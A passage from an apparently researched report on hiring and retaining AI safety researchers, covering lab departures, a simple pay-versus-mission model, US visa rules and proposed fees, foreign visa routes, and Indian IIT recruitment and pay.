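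Where people go after leaving DeepMind also suggests that safety isn't the main attraction. In the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta, which is not known for caution about AI, attracted nearly as many as Anthropic. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet gone public. DeepMind had also introduced a six-month embargo on some papers, which would drive away researchers who value publishing highly.

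Shares can't fully explain Anthropic's advantage in keeping staff either, because OpenAI also offered shares before a possible listing and still lost people at a higher rate. The rest could come from safety, faster growth in Anthropic's share price, the popularity of its Claude models with developers, or the autonomy that employees described to SignalFire.

Comparing safety researchers with other researchers would be a better test. Both groups hold the same company's shares, so if safety researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic at a much higher rate than other researchers, the share price would be a poor explanation. The published figures don't separate the two groups. A reputation for safety probably matters a lot to safety researchers and much less to everyone else.

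Anthropic's stock market listing will provide another test, because employees who can sell their shares have less financial reason to stay. Palazzolo raised the possibility that employees would leave in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees*, published on the day of the listing. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had already lost three core members within two weeks, and its product lead, Cat Wu, had joined OpenAI, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*. Three departures from a product team are weak evidence about safety researchers, though.

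### Departures on principle

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI at least partly on principle. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. On the day Anthropic went public, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

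Leike's move left OpenAI with one fewer safety researcher but didn't reduce the number in the field. A researcher who gives up safety research to campaign does reduce that number, though campaigning may still make AI safer. Someone who moves between labs may also lose little or no pay, whereas Coxon left two months before the listing and presumably gave up any unvested shares.

Public resignations are a poor guide to how often people leave on principle, because someone who leaves over safety usually has more reason to announce it than someone who leaves for a higher salary. Other employees may share the same objections but stay until their shares vest.

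Anthropic's reputation is now in dispute among the people it used to attract. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it still puts safety at the centre of its work and wants AI companies to compete on safety. Zeki's 2025 ratio for Anthropic predates Coxon's resignation, so it can't show whether the dispute has made recruitment harder.

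Researchers who are concerned about safety don't always go into safety research. Someone who believes the most careful lab should stay ahead may join Anthropic to make its models more capable, as some alumni of safety fellowships have done.

### How much the mission has to be worth

A simple model shows how strongly someone must care about safety to accept lower pay. Suppose satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of pay, so that each doubling of pay adds the same amount, and that working on safety adds a further amount, *m*:

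> Satisfaction = ln(pay) + *m*

An invented researcher can earn $200,000 in safety or $800,000 elsewhere, where *m* is zero. The researcher accepts the safety job if:

> ln(200,000) + *m* ≥ ln(800,000), which means *m* ≥ ln(4) ≈ 1.39

An *m* of 1.39 means a safety job is as attractive as another job with four times the pay. By the same formula, the 17% pay cut among startup employees corresponds to an *m* of only about 0.19.

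| Safety offer | Other offer | Gap | Lowest *m* at which the person accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 | 1.39 |
| $400,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 | 0.69 |
| $500,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 | 0.47 |
| $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | 0.92 |

If the ratio between the two offers falls from four to two, the threshold also halves, to 0.69. Halving the dollar gap lowers the threshold more if the safety employer raises its offer than if the other employer cuts its own, because the ratio falls further.

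How many more people would accept depends on how *m* varies between them. If *m* follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.6, doubling safety pay raises the share of willing people from about 1% (*m* above 1.39) to 12% (*m* above 0.69), a twelvefold increase. With a standard deviation of 1, the share rises from 8% to 24%, a threefold increase.

The logarithm is also an assumption. Someone who plans to donate everything above $200,000 may value the last dollar as much as the first, and would need a stronger reason to turn down the higher offer than the logarithm implies. A weaker reason would be enough for someone who sees little use for more than $300,000.

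Researchers could estimate the real distribution with Sauermann and Roach's method, by asking machine learning graduates for the lowest salary they would accept in each of two jobs that differ only in whether the work is on safety. A graduate who answers $200,000 for the safety job and $300,000 for the other has an *m* of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The sample would have to come from machine learning graduates in general, because people who apply for safety jobs care more than most about working on safety.

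Answers to hypothetical questions would need to be checked against real decisions. Fellowships and safety employers could ask everyone they make an offer to, including those who decline, what other offers they had and which job they took. Each decision bounds one person's *m*. For example, someone who takes $200,000 over $800,000 has an *m* of at least 1.39, provided the jobs are otherwise equally attractive. With enough decisions at different pay ratios, researchers could estimate the share of people above any threshold, at least among those who get offers from both sides.

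## How immigration rules decide who can take which job

A foreign graduate can only accept a job that comes with permission to work. In 2024, foreign students earned about 3,300 of the 6,000 PhDs (55%) that US universities awarded in "AI software" fields, according to Stanford HAI's degree statistics.

Those who stay mostly follow the same route. They study on an F-1 student visa, work for up to three years on Optional Practical Training (OPT), move to an H-1B or O-1 work visa, and apply for permanent residence (a green card). The table shows the route as it stood in early December 2026.

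| Step | Who applies | How long it lasts | Yearly limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | Student with a university place | Until the degree ends | None | Tuition, unless funded |
| OPT | Student, on the university's recommendation | 1 year, plus 2 in science and engineering | None | A few hundred dollars |
| H-1B, most employers | Employer | Usually up to 6 years | 85,000, by weighted draw | $215 to register, then filing and legal fees |
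| H-1B, cap-exempt employers | University or research body | Usually up to 6 years | None | Filing and legal fees |
| O-1 | Employer or agent | 3 years at first, renewable | None | Filing and legal fees |
| Green card | Employer, or sometimes the researcher | Permanent | About 140,000, including family members | Filing and legal fees |

### The first three years after graduation

OPT is the easiest step for a small employer because the student, not the employer, applies for it. A university official recommends the student, who then applies to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). The work must relate to the student's main subject. Students can get 12 months of OPT at each level of education and another 24 months after a science or engineering degree, according to *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026).

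In the first year, a graduate can join an organisation that has never sponsored a visa. For the two-year extension, the employer must use a federal system that checks whether staff are legally allowed to work, and must agree a training plan with the graduate. These requirements take far less work than an H-1B petition, so a new safety group can hire a foreign graduate much more easily during these three years than afterwards.

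The Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) reports that 67% of foreign PhD graduates use OPT, compared with 54% of all F-1 graduates. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the immigration system, uses a figure of about 20%, which it gets by dividing one year's participants by all enrolled foreign students, including those years from graduating. The Institute for Progress is a think tank that opposes the department's plans for OPT, but its objection to that calculation is sound.

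### How the H-1B draw works

Congress limits most employers to a combined 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus 20,000 with advanced degrees from US universities. In March, employers register the people they want to hire and pay $215 for each, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced*. If too many people are registered, USCIS draws names, and employers can file full petitions for the people selected, whose jobs usually start in October.

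Until 2026 the H-1B draw was random, so someone with an offer of $400,000 had the same chance as someone with an offer of $80,000. In the last random draw, USCIS selected 120,141 of 343,981 eligible registrations, or about 35%, according to figures collected by the law firm WSM Immigration.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), in force since 27 February 2026, changed the H-1B visa lottery. It sorts job offers into four wage levels and enters each person in the draw once for level I, twice for level II, three times for level III and four times for level IV. The levels compare an offer with pay for the same occupation in the same area, so a $150,000 research job could be at a high level in a small city and a low one in San Francisco.

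The $350,000 minimum salary that Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers would almost certainly be at wage level IV, as would most researcher salaries at leading quant firms. A start-up that pays $140,000 and a large block of shares is at a disadvantage, because shares don't count towards the wage level.

Before the first weighted H-1B draw, the law firm Akin Gump estimated the odds of selection at 61% for wage level IV, 46% for level III and 31% for level II, according to Particle.news' *DHS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection for FY 2027*. The same proportions imply about 15% for level I. The last column below is calculated for someone who enters three draws at the same wage level.

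| Wage level | Chance in one draw | Chance of success in three draws |
|---|---|---|
| I | 15% | 39% |
| II | 31% | 67% |
| III | 46% | 84% |
| IV | 61% | 94% |

Three years of OPT usually cover three March draws, while one year covers only one. A science graduate at level II who couldn't get the extension would have a 31% chance of being selected instead of 67%. The extension is worth less to someone at level IV, whose chance is already 61% in the first year.

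The estimates were probably too pessimistic for 2026, because far fewer people entered the lottery. Employers submitted 211,600 registrations, 38.5% fewer than the year before, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. USCIS hadn't published the selection rate by July, when the law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the cap had been met without a second round. If the agency selected as many people as in the previous year, the average chance of selection was about 57%.

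The weighting also matters less when each entry has higher odds. If each entry has a 15% chance, four entries give a 48% chance of at least one success, about three times the chance with one entry. If each entry has a 40% chance, four give 87%, only about twice the chance with one.

People with US advanced degrees made up 71.5% of those selected in the H-1B lottery in 2026, up from 57%, and only 17.7% of the selected registrations were at the lowest wage level. The increase looks good for machine learning PhDs, but weighting the lottery by wage level may not be its only cause. Employers also faced a $100,000 charge on many H-1B workers recruited from abroad, few of whom would have had US degrees. If employers stopped registering these workers, the share with US degrees would have risen even in an unweighted lottery.

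The Labor Department has also proposed raising the minimum wages for sponsored workers, which SHRM expects will make early-career staff more expensive to sponsor. A lab already pays far above any likely minimum, but a small company that isn't cap-exempt might have to raise its offer to stay at the same wage level.

### Employers that can skip the draw

Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, nonprofit research organisations and government research organisations are exempt from the H-1B cap, so they can sponsor a worker at any time of year without entering the draw. This could give safety nonprofits an advantage over labs, which are companies and have to enter it.

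Safety nonprofits don't qualify for the exemption automatically. Since January 2025, research has had to be a "fundamental activity" of the organisation, which is a looser test than the earlier requirement that it be primarily engaged in research. A group that mostly runs experiments on models, such as METR or FAR.AI, has a plausible case, while a campaign group or training programme has a weaker one. A governance institute might have to show that its reports are research rather than advocacy. A new group without its own charitable status may have trouble qualifying at all.

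A cap exemption matters most when a graduate has little time left on OPT. Suppose a researcher with one H-1B draw left has two offers, one from a lab at wage level IV and one from an exempt nonprofit. By Akin Gump's estimate, the lab has a 39% chance of failing to get them an H-1B, a risk the nonprofit doesn't face. With three draws left, the lab's risk falls to 6%, and much higher pay at the lab could easily outweigh it.

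The exemption belongs to the job, so if someone who has only held exempt jobs wants to move to a lab, the lab must enter them in the draw. This makes it harder for labs to recruit from nonprofits and universities, although a lab can register the same person every March while they stay in their current job. A researcher can also take a second H-1B job at a company without entering the draw, for as long as they keep the exempt one. That could suit a safety start-up with a close university partner.

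Government institutes benefit less from the exemption. CAISI, the American AI testing body, could probably qualify as a government research organisation, but federal agencies seldom hire non-citizens.

### The O-1 for researchers with a strong record

The O-1 visa has no lottery and no annual cap. An applicant without a major international award must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include scholarly articles, original contributions, judging other people's work, press coverage, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay. USCIS has approved more than nine in ten O-1 petitions in recent years, but lawyers discourage weak applicants from filing, so the approval rate doesn't show how likely a typical machine learning graduate would be to succeed.

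A new PhD with several conference papers, many citations and experience as a reviewer may qualify. An engineer who joined a company straight from a bachelor's degree usually needs more time to qualify. People who have published little because their employer keeps research secret also find it harder, although a very high salary can help them.

Safety researchers sometimes publish important work on blogs and forums instead of at conferences. They can use expert letters and citations to show that the work mattered, but an immigration officer can recognise a conventional paper more easily. Foreign researchers therefore have a reason to spend time publishing formally, even when an informal post would reach their colleagues sooner.

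### Permanent residence and changing jobs

The usual employer-sponsored route to a green card begins with a search for qualified American workers. The Labor Department must confirm that none is available before the employer can petition, and this stage alone often takes more than a year. Strong researchers can avoid it by applying for themselves if they have extraordinary ability or can show that their work is in the national interest.

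Another category is for outstanding researchers whose employer petitions for them. A private employer can use this category only if it has at least three full-time researchers and a record of research achievements. Labs easily meet these requirements, but a very new safety group may not.

The wait for a green card depends on country of birth, because people born in any one country can normally receive no more than about 7% of the green cards. Indians in the category for advanced degrees have waited more than a decade, and Chinese applicants several years. Both groups can usually extend their H-1B status while they wait.

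In January 2026, the US government announced a pause on immigrant visas for nationals of 75 countries. The law firm Adams and Reese wrote in *The New H-1B Cap "Weighted Lottery" Final Rule* (2026) that the pause shouldn't affect H-1B registration, because the H-1B is a temporary visa. A national of one of these countries could therefore start a job in the United States but be unable to plan on staying permanently.

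H-1B workers who lose their jobs before getting a green card generally have 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the US. This is a serious risk at a nonprofit that depends on one yearly grant. Waiting for a green card also makes it harder to start a new safety organisation, because a founder normally needs a work visa through the organisation they are still setting up.

### The $100,000 H-1B charge

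The most disputed change of the past two years is a $100,000 charge on new H-1B workers, which President Trump introduced by proclamation in September 2025. One federal court upheld it that December. On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that Sorokin considered it a tax Congress hadn't authorised.

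The government appealed and asked to keep charging the fee during the appeal. The First Circuit Court of Appeals refused on 24 July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). In September Trump nevertheless extended the fee to 21 September 2027, as The New Indian Express reported in *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).

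A second judge ruled against the charge in late September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026). The California judge vacated the policies federal agencies had used to apply it, because the agencies hadn't followed the required rulemaking procedures (Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). The charge was therefore still blocked in early December. Since the two rulings rest on different grounds, winning the Massachusetts appeal might not be enough to restore it.

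The administration is also trying to introduce a similar fee through normal rule-making. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published on 25 August, proposes a fee of $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap, including those for people with US advanced degrees. The public had 30 days to comment, and no final rule appears to have followed.

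Employers would pay the two charges for different people.

| New H-1B hire | $100,000 charge (blocked) | $103,265 fee (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Student in the US who joins a lab | Generally no | Yes |
| Student in the US who joins a cap-exempt nonprofit | Generally no | No |
| Recruit from abroad who joins a lab | Yes | Yes |
| Recruit from abroad who joins a cap-exempt nonprofit | Yes | No |

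The blocked charge is worse for a research nonprofit that recruits abroad, and the proposed fee is worse for a company that hires graduates of American universities. For a researcher at Anthropic, $103,265 is slightly less than the company's average staff cost for one month. A small for-profit safety company might have to choose between sponsoring two people and hiring another engineer.

DHS expects the fee to raise $8.8 billion a year, according to a Xinhua report from August 2026. That figure assumes employers would still fill all 85,000 places. If many employers stopped applying, the rest would have better odds in the lottery. Labs and quant firms, which can easily afford the fee, could then hire foreign researchers more easily than they can now.

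### Proposed fees for practical training

The proposal that would affect new PhDs soonest is the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published on 8 October. It would charge $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for any later OPT. The fees for a science graduate who used all three years would total $100,000.

In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Shen (2026) argues that one student could incur the fee several times. The fees would apparently total at least $130,000 for a student who used OPT for an internship before finishing the degree, then for a first job, and then for the extension. Students can instead do some internships under a separate permission, Curricular Practical Training.

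Universities would have to pay the proposed $70,000 fee when they recommend a student for Optional Practical Training (OPT), according to *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (Alonso, 2026). DHS says they could pass the cost on to students or employers (*DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Certified Schools' First OPT Recommendations*, EconoTimes, 2026). Few universities could cover the fee for all their students, since nearly 290,000 students had OPT permission in 2024.

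The effect on safety research depends heavily on who pays the fee. A lab could cover $100,000 for a researcher it badly wanted. A nonprofit that spends $250,000 a year on each researcher would have to spend 40% more on that researcher in the first year if it paid the whole sum at once. Cap-exempt status wouldn't exempt a nonprofit from the proposed OPT fee, which is unrelated to the H-1B cap, but a cap-exempt nonprofit could skip OPT and sponsor the graduate for an H-1B immediately. That would be slower and require a lawyer, but it would cost far less than $70,000.

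DHS presents the fee as a way to reduce fraud. It found more than 10,000 OPT participants, about 3% of the total, working for what it called "highly suspect employers". The Institute for Progress argues that the government could bar those employers directly. DHS also wants universities to recommend only their best students, so the fee's likely effect, a smaller programme, is also one of DHS's aims.

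The Institute for Progress used a recent economics paper to estimate that participation would fall by 23–99%, a range too wide to be of much use. In the institute's own survey, foreign students were 40–80% less likely to say they would try to stay under fees like these. A student who imagined paying $100,000 personally might well plan to leave, but change their mind if an employer offered to pay. Machine learning PhDs with offers from labs are probably among the least affected.

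Shen argues that DHS may charge only what it costs to provide immigration services, and that DHS took the amount from the H-1B charge instead of calculating those costs. The Chamber has an interest in the outcome because it represents many employers that hire through OPT, but the objection resembles the reasoning that defeated the H-1B charge in June. DHS says its proposed H-1B fee would recover part of the government's costs, which may make that fee easier to defend.

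Comments on the OPT fees closed on 9 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026). DHS must review them before it can issue a final rule, and students whose OPT it approves before the fees take effect won't have to pay them. A student graduating in 2027 therefore can't yet know whether the first year of work will cost a few hundred dollars or more than $70,000.

### The four-year limit on student stays

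Foreign students can normally stay in the United States as long as they are making progress on their degree. A DHS rule would have replaced this with a fixed stay of up to four years, after which students would have had to apply to the government for an extension. Computing PhDs usually take longer than four years, so most doctoral students would have needed an extension to finish.

According to Envoy Global's *U.S. Federal Court Vacates Fixed Terms of Admission* (2026), a federal court in Massachusetts vacated the rule on 16 November 2026, and the old system remains in place. The limit would have affected safety research most by making long doctorates riskier. Students near the end of a PhD are often the most experienced junior researchers in a group, and some would have been waiting for a decision while looking for jobs.

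### How many researchers stay

The older evidence suggests that most foreign PhDs stay despite the obstacles. Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022), in *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, found that about 77% of foreign students who finished science and engineering PhDs at US universities between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the country in early 2017. The rate was higher for the two groups that generally waited longest for green cards, at about 90% for Chinese graduates and 87% for Indian graduates.

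These high rates are evidence that long waits alone don't drive most researchers away, but the rules can still do harm. Someone can stay for ten years and spend all ten at a large company because a smaller employer couldn't sponsor them. The rates also describe people who graduated before the recent changes, when students could be more confident about what would happen next.

Conference authors also say that immigration rules influence where they work. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. Respondents most often considered professional opportunity important. Just under half considered a country's immigration policies important, and about a quarter said that current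 immigration difficulties were a deciding factor.

The survey took place in 2019, so it is a poor guide to how researchers would react to a $100,000 fee. It also asked what people preferred or expected, and not everyone who considers moving does. But the order of the answers is consistent with the stay rates. Researchers tolerate a country's bad immigration system when the best jobs are there, but they may become less willing to do so if good jobs appear elsewhere.

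More recently, Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, with an 80% fall in the last year. By those figures, arrivals were still at about 55% of their 2017 level in 2024, then dropped to 11% in 2025.

A fall that sudden could reflect the new restrictions, but it may partly be an artefact of the data. No visa statistic identifies AI researchers, so counts like this rely on career records such as online profiles and publications. These often lag a move by months, which makes the latest year look too low. Someone who arrived as a student may also appear in the data only when they publish or take a job, or may never be counted as having moved. The direction of the trend is more believable than the exact percentage.

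The figure also measures arrivals, not the number of researchers in the country. The United States could attract very few new people and still have the largest AI workforce for years if those already there stayed. The figure may also have fallen because more researchers can now find good jobs at home, as China's growing share of NeurIPS authors suggests.

If the share of the 3,300 foreign PhDs who stay in the United States fell from 77% to 60%, about 560 fewer would remain each year. If 1% of them would have become safety researchers, the field in the United States would lose roughly five or six people a year, compared with a worldwide net gain of about 100. The true loss could be several times larger, because most people who train for safety research don't have a PhD and the 1% is only a guess. Some of those who left would still do safety research in another country.

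### Whether small safety organisations lose out like start-ups

Visa rules may affect which employer people choose more than whether they stay. Roach and Skrentny (2019), in *Why Foreign STEM PhDs Are Unlikely to Work for US Technology Startups*, followed science and engineering students from American doctoral programmes into their first jobs. Foreign graduates applied for start-up jobs and received offers about as often as Americans did, but were 56% less likely to work at one.

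Differences in visa sponsorship between start-ups and established companies explained part of the gap, but differences in willingness to take risks or in pay preferences didn't. Foreign workers who began at an established company and later got a green card were more likely to move to a start-up than to another established company. That supports the visa explanation, because the same people chose differently once they no longer needed a sponsor.

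Optional Practical Training (OPT) would have let many of these graduates work at a start-up for up to three years. Some probably turned the offers down because they were thinking about who would sponsor their visas afterwards. If so, a safety organisation can lose a candidate over a visa the candidate won't need for years.

Many safety organisations are as small as start-ups. The active technical organisations on McAleese's 2025 list had about nine staff on average, and most had fewer, because a few large ones raise the average. A group that small rarely has anyone who knows immigration law. It may also have only a year or two of funding, which worries people whose right to stay depends on their job.

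But a cap-exempt research nonprofit can offer an H-1B without the lottery, which a start-up can't. The lottery is probably a large part of why start-ups are risky for foreign graduates, since even a company willing to sponsor may fail to get a visa. The 56% gap should therefore be much smaller at established research nonprofits, if they know they qualify and tell applicants early. The gap is probably close to the full 56% at for-profit safety companies, and could be just as large at new nonprofits whose cap-exempt status is uncertain.

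Nobody appears to have directly compared how much pay and immigration rules affect whether foreign graduates join safety nonprofits or labs. The most useful data would be the share who accept offers from each, and the reasons others refuse. If most of those who refuse a nonprofit give pay as the reason, better immigration advice won't change much. If many wrongly believe that a nonprofit can't sponsor them, funders could fix the problem by paying for a shared immigration lawyer.

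### Routes into other countries

Several governments offer visas that don't depend on a draw, and some don't require a job offer.

| Place | Route | Is a job offer needed? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Global Talent visa | No | Endorsement, or a recognised award or fellowship |
| UK | High Potential Individual visa | No | Recent degree from a leading foreign university |
| Canada | Express Entry | Not always | Enough points for education, age, language and experience |
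| Canada | Global Talent Stream | Yes | Specialist job or a qualifying employer |
| EU | Blue Card | Yes | Graduate job above a national salary threshold |
| EU | Researcher permit | Hosting agreement | A recognised research organisation as host |
| China | K visa, since October 2025 | No | Young science or technology graduate |

Britain's visa routes are the best fit for someone who wants to try safety research. A new PhD from a leading American university can get a High Potential Individual visa for three years and work for almost any employer without sponsorship. The Global Talent visa lasts up to five years and can lead to permanent residence after three. Applicants usually pay for either visa in advance, including a healthcare surcharge of about £1,000 a year, which is a lot for a student but very small compared with the fees proposed in the United States.

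In 2023 Canada tried to attract workers directly from the American system by offering three-year work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders, and it reached its application limit within two days. This is good evidence that H-1B holders wanted an alternative, but it doesn't show how many moved, since a permit is also useful as a backup.

In the EU, someone who wants to move for a company job generally needs an offer first, and pay thresholds and procedures vary between member states. China's K visa doesn't require an employer to sponsor the applicant, but it is new and there is little evidence of how many AI researchers have used it. Language, politics and the location of the leading models will matter more than the visa to most foreign safety researchers. China's own graduates don't need a visa to return, and they are probably the largest group of AI researchers who could move there from the United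 States.

Getting a visa is easier than finding a safety job in these countries. London has the most options outside the United States, with Google DeepMind, offices of American labs, the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. But foreigners who can get a visa may still be unable to join the institute, because British civil service jobs have nationality requirements and applicants usually need to have lived in the UK for some years to pass security checks. The European AI Office mostly hires EU citizens. Canada has a government safety institute, strong university groups and LawZero, a safety nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, but few other specialist employers.

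Labs can work around immigration restrictions more easily than nonprofits. They can hire someone in London or Zurich and, after a year, may be able to transfer them to the United States on an L-1 visa, which has no yearly cap. A nonprofit without foreign offices can still employ a researcher remotely through a local payroll company. Remote staff miss some informal supervision and may not get access to sensitive models, but remote work suits experienced researchers whose projects need little more than a computer and a cloud account.

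New researchers are harder to place this way because they need more supervision. There are about 600 technical safety researchers worldwide, so employers in any one country outside the United States can't take on many beginners at short notice. If 100 more people a year went to London to look for safety jobs, most would compete with existing applicants for the same posts.

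## How India's training pipeline works

Immigration rules affect Indian graduates more than most, because many of the strongest study or work abroad. A large share of these start at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's leading public engineering universities. The 23 IITs admit undergraduates through a national exam, so economists can compare where people with the same score at 18 went afterwards.

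### From the entrance examination to a university place

Applicants first take a screening exam, and roughly the top 250,000 may then sit the Joint Entrance Examination (Advanced), which covers mathematics, physics and chemistry. According to the JEE (Advanced) (2026) results, 187,389 people registered, 179,694 sat both papers and 56,880 qualified. More than three people qualify for each undergraduate place at the IITs, which have just over 17,000 places according to *List of IIT top colleges in india*, a guide by the coaching company Prerna Education.

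After the results, candidates list the combinations of institute and subject they want, and the highest-ranked candidate chooses first. The most popular combinations fill almost at once. *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration* (Choudhury, Ganguli and Gaulé, 2023), a study of IIT entrants, reports that computer science at IIT Bombay had about 40 places in 2010 and that a national rank of 100 wasn't good enough to get one. Someone ranked 2,000th might have to choose between computer science at a newer IIT and civil engineering at an older one. An IIT graduate's degree subject is therefore a poor guide to what they wanted to study, and an employer that considers only computer science graduates will miss some able programmers.

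There appears to be no combined count of computing graduates across the IITs, but two sources allow a rough estimate. In IIT Guwahati's *Placement Report 2026* (2026), about a quarter of the BTech (four-year engineering degree) students seeking jobs had studied computer science, mathematics and computing, or data science and AI. Among the top scorers of 2010, 16% studied computer science. If these shares hold across 17,000 places, the IITs produce about 2,700–4,400 computing graduates a year.

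India produces about 1.5 million new engineering graduates a year, according to Academic Jobs' *IndiaAI Mission Training Initiative*. Only about 1% of them come from the IITs. Far less is known about the careers of the other 99%, some of whom must be as good at machine learning as the average IIT graduate.

### How campus recruitment works

Campus recruitment starts nearly two years before graduation. In July, at the start of their third year, students compete for internships the following summer. A company that likes an intern can make a pre-placement offer, which is a job offer made before the main recruitment season. That season opens on 1 December of the final year with several days of interviews, and a second phase follows in January.

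Internships are becoming a more important route to a job. IIT Kanpur counted 817 offers on the first day of the December 2026 season, including 313 pre-placement offers, according to Business Standard's *Fewer software roles, new recruiters reshape IIT campus placements* (2026). Students had accepted 271 of the pre-placement offers.

The 817 offers were 22% more than the 672 that IIT Kanpur (2025) reported for the first day of the previous season. IIT Guwahati's first two days brought more than 850 offers, about 10% more than in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Guwahati Placement 2027* (2026). Companies may be making their offers earlier, so these increases don't show that the whole season will be better. People involved in recruitment told Business Standard that companies wanted fewer conventional software engineers and that an institute now had to approach 100 companies to place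 as many students as 30 to 40 used to hire. The newer IITs were affected most.

Job offers aren't always secure either. The IITs barred 22 companies from campus hiring for two seasons after employers failed to honour more than 150 offers to the class of 2026, about 40 of them from Oracle (Sakshi Post, *IITs Restrict Oracle and 21 Other Companies From Campus Hiring*, 2026). That is a small number across 23 institutes, but it could make students more wary of unfamiliar employers, such as a safety nonprofit with one year of funding.

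### Typical pay and record offers

Indian newspapers report the largest offers every December. Business Today's *IIT placements* (2026) lists top offers of 26 million rupees from the trading firm NK Securities and 23 million from its competitor QuadEye. The Straits Times' *India's quantitative trading firms pay new grads US$200,000 in talent war* (2026) puts QuadEye's top offer at 24 million rupees, nearly twice what it offered in 2025. QuadEye is hiring 40 of the roughly 17,000 IIT students looking for jobs this season, or about one in 425.

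Medians are a much better guide to what graduates give up by turning down a job to do safety research. The table uses an exchange rate of 92 rupees to the dollar.

| Graduates or offer | Yearly pay in rupees | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| IIT Madras, four-year degrees, 2023–24 | Median 1.75 million | $19,000 |
| IIT Bombay, all degrees, 2024–25 | Median 2.0 million | $22,000 |
| IIT Guwahati, BTech, 2025–26 | Median 2.2 million | $24,000 |
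| IIT Guwahati, computer science BTech, 2025–26 | Median 5.1 million | $55,000 |
| QuadEye, highest offer, 2026 | 24 million | $260,000 |

The IIT Madras median is from NIRF's *Data Submitted by Institution for India Rankings '2025'* (2025), part of the government's university rankings, and the IIT Bombay median is from The Free Press Journal. All of the medians exclude people who didn't find a job through the placement office. At IIT Guwahati, 81% of BTech students who registered for placements got one, as did 91% of the computer science students who registered.

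Averages are less useful than medians because a few huge offers can raise them a lot. If ten of IIT Guwahati's 670 employed BTech graduates each earned 24 million rupees instead of the median, the average would rise by about 330,000 rupees, while the median would hardly change. The BTech average was 3.0 million rupees, about a third above the median.

Even these figures overstate what graduates take home. Indian employers usually quote the total cost to the company, which can include bonuses, shares and benefits. Mint, a business newspaper, reported that the pay for a job at NK Securities worth about 8 million rupees included a fixed bonus of 2.5 million, a joining bonus of 200,000, variable pay and non-cash benefits.

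A safety nonprofit could compete on pay more easily in India than in San Francisco. A salary of $60,000 would be above the median for IIT Guwahati's computer scientists and about two and a half times the median for all its BTech graduates. It would be less than a quarter of QuadEye's best offer, but most graduates don't receive such an offer.

### Trading firms, labs and research offices

Quant firms used to hire very few people from each IIT. In *IIT Placements* (Sachdeva, 2026), a student at IIT Kharagpur said the institute had 38 quant internship offers this year, up from about 20 last year and 10 the year before. The highest stipend was 4 million rupees ($43,000) a month. Another student had turned down Google and said many others had too.

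Students at IIT Bombay and IIT Kanpur described higher stipends but fewer places, so growth at one institute isn't evidence of growth everywhere. Some firms that took 20 interns from IIT Bombay last year took only five or six this year. All of these figures come from anonymous students, who may not know about every offer. If each of the five oldest IITs had as many quant internships as Kharagpur, the total would be 190, or about 4–7% of the estimated number of computing graduates from all the IITs.

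The students quant firms hire are probably well above average, though, and the firms can also offer jobs abroad. Da Vinci, a Dutch trading firm, offers new Indian graduates more than €200,000 for jobs in Amsterdam, Miami, Hong Kong and Mumbai, according to The Straits Times. Banks in India usually pay new IIT graduates 1–2.5 million rupees. Some chief technology officers at these banks earn about 10 million rupees after decades of work, less than half of QuadEye's highest offer to a new graduate.

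Frontier labs are much less visible on campus. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised jobs in India and announced offices there, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic Announce Multiple Job Openings in India*, but neither appears to recruit through IIT placements. Google made at least ten offers at IIT Delhi in 2025, according to Storyboard18, but those offers were for Google as a whole, so they are weak evidence of hiring at Google DeepMind.

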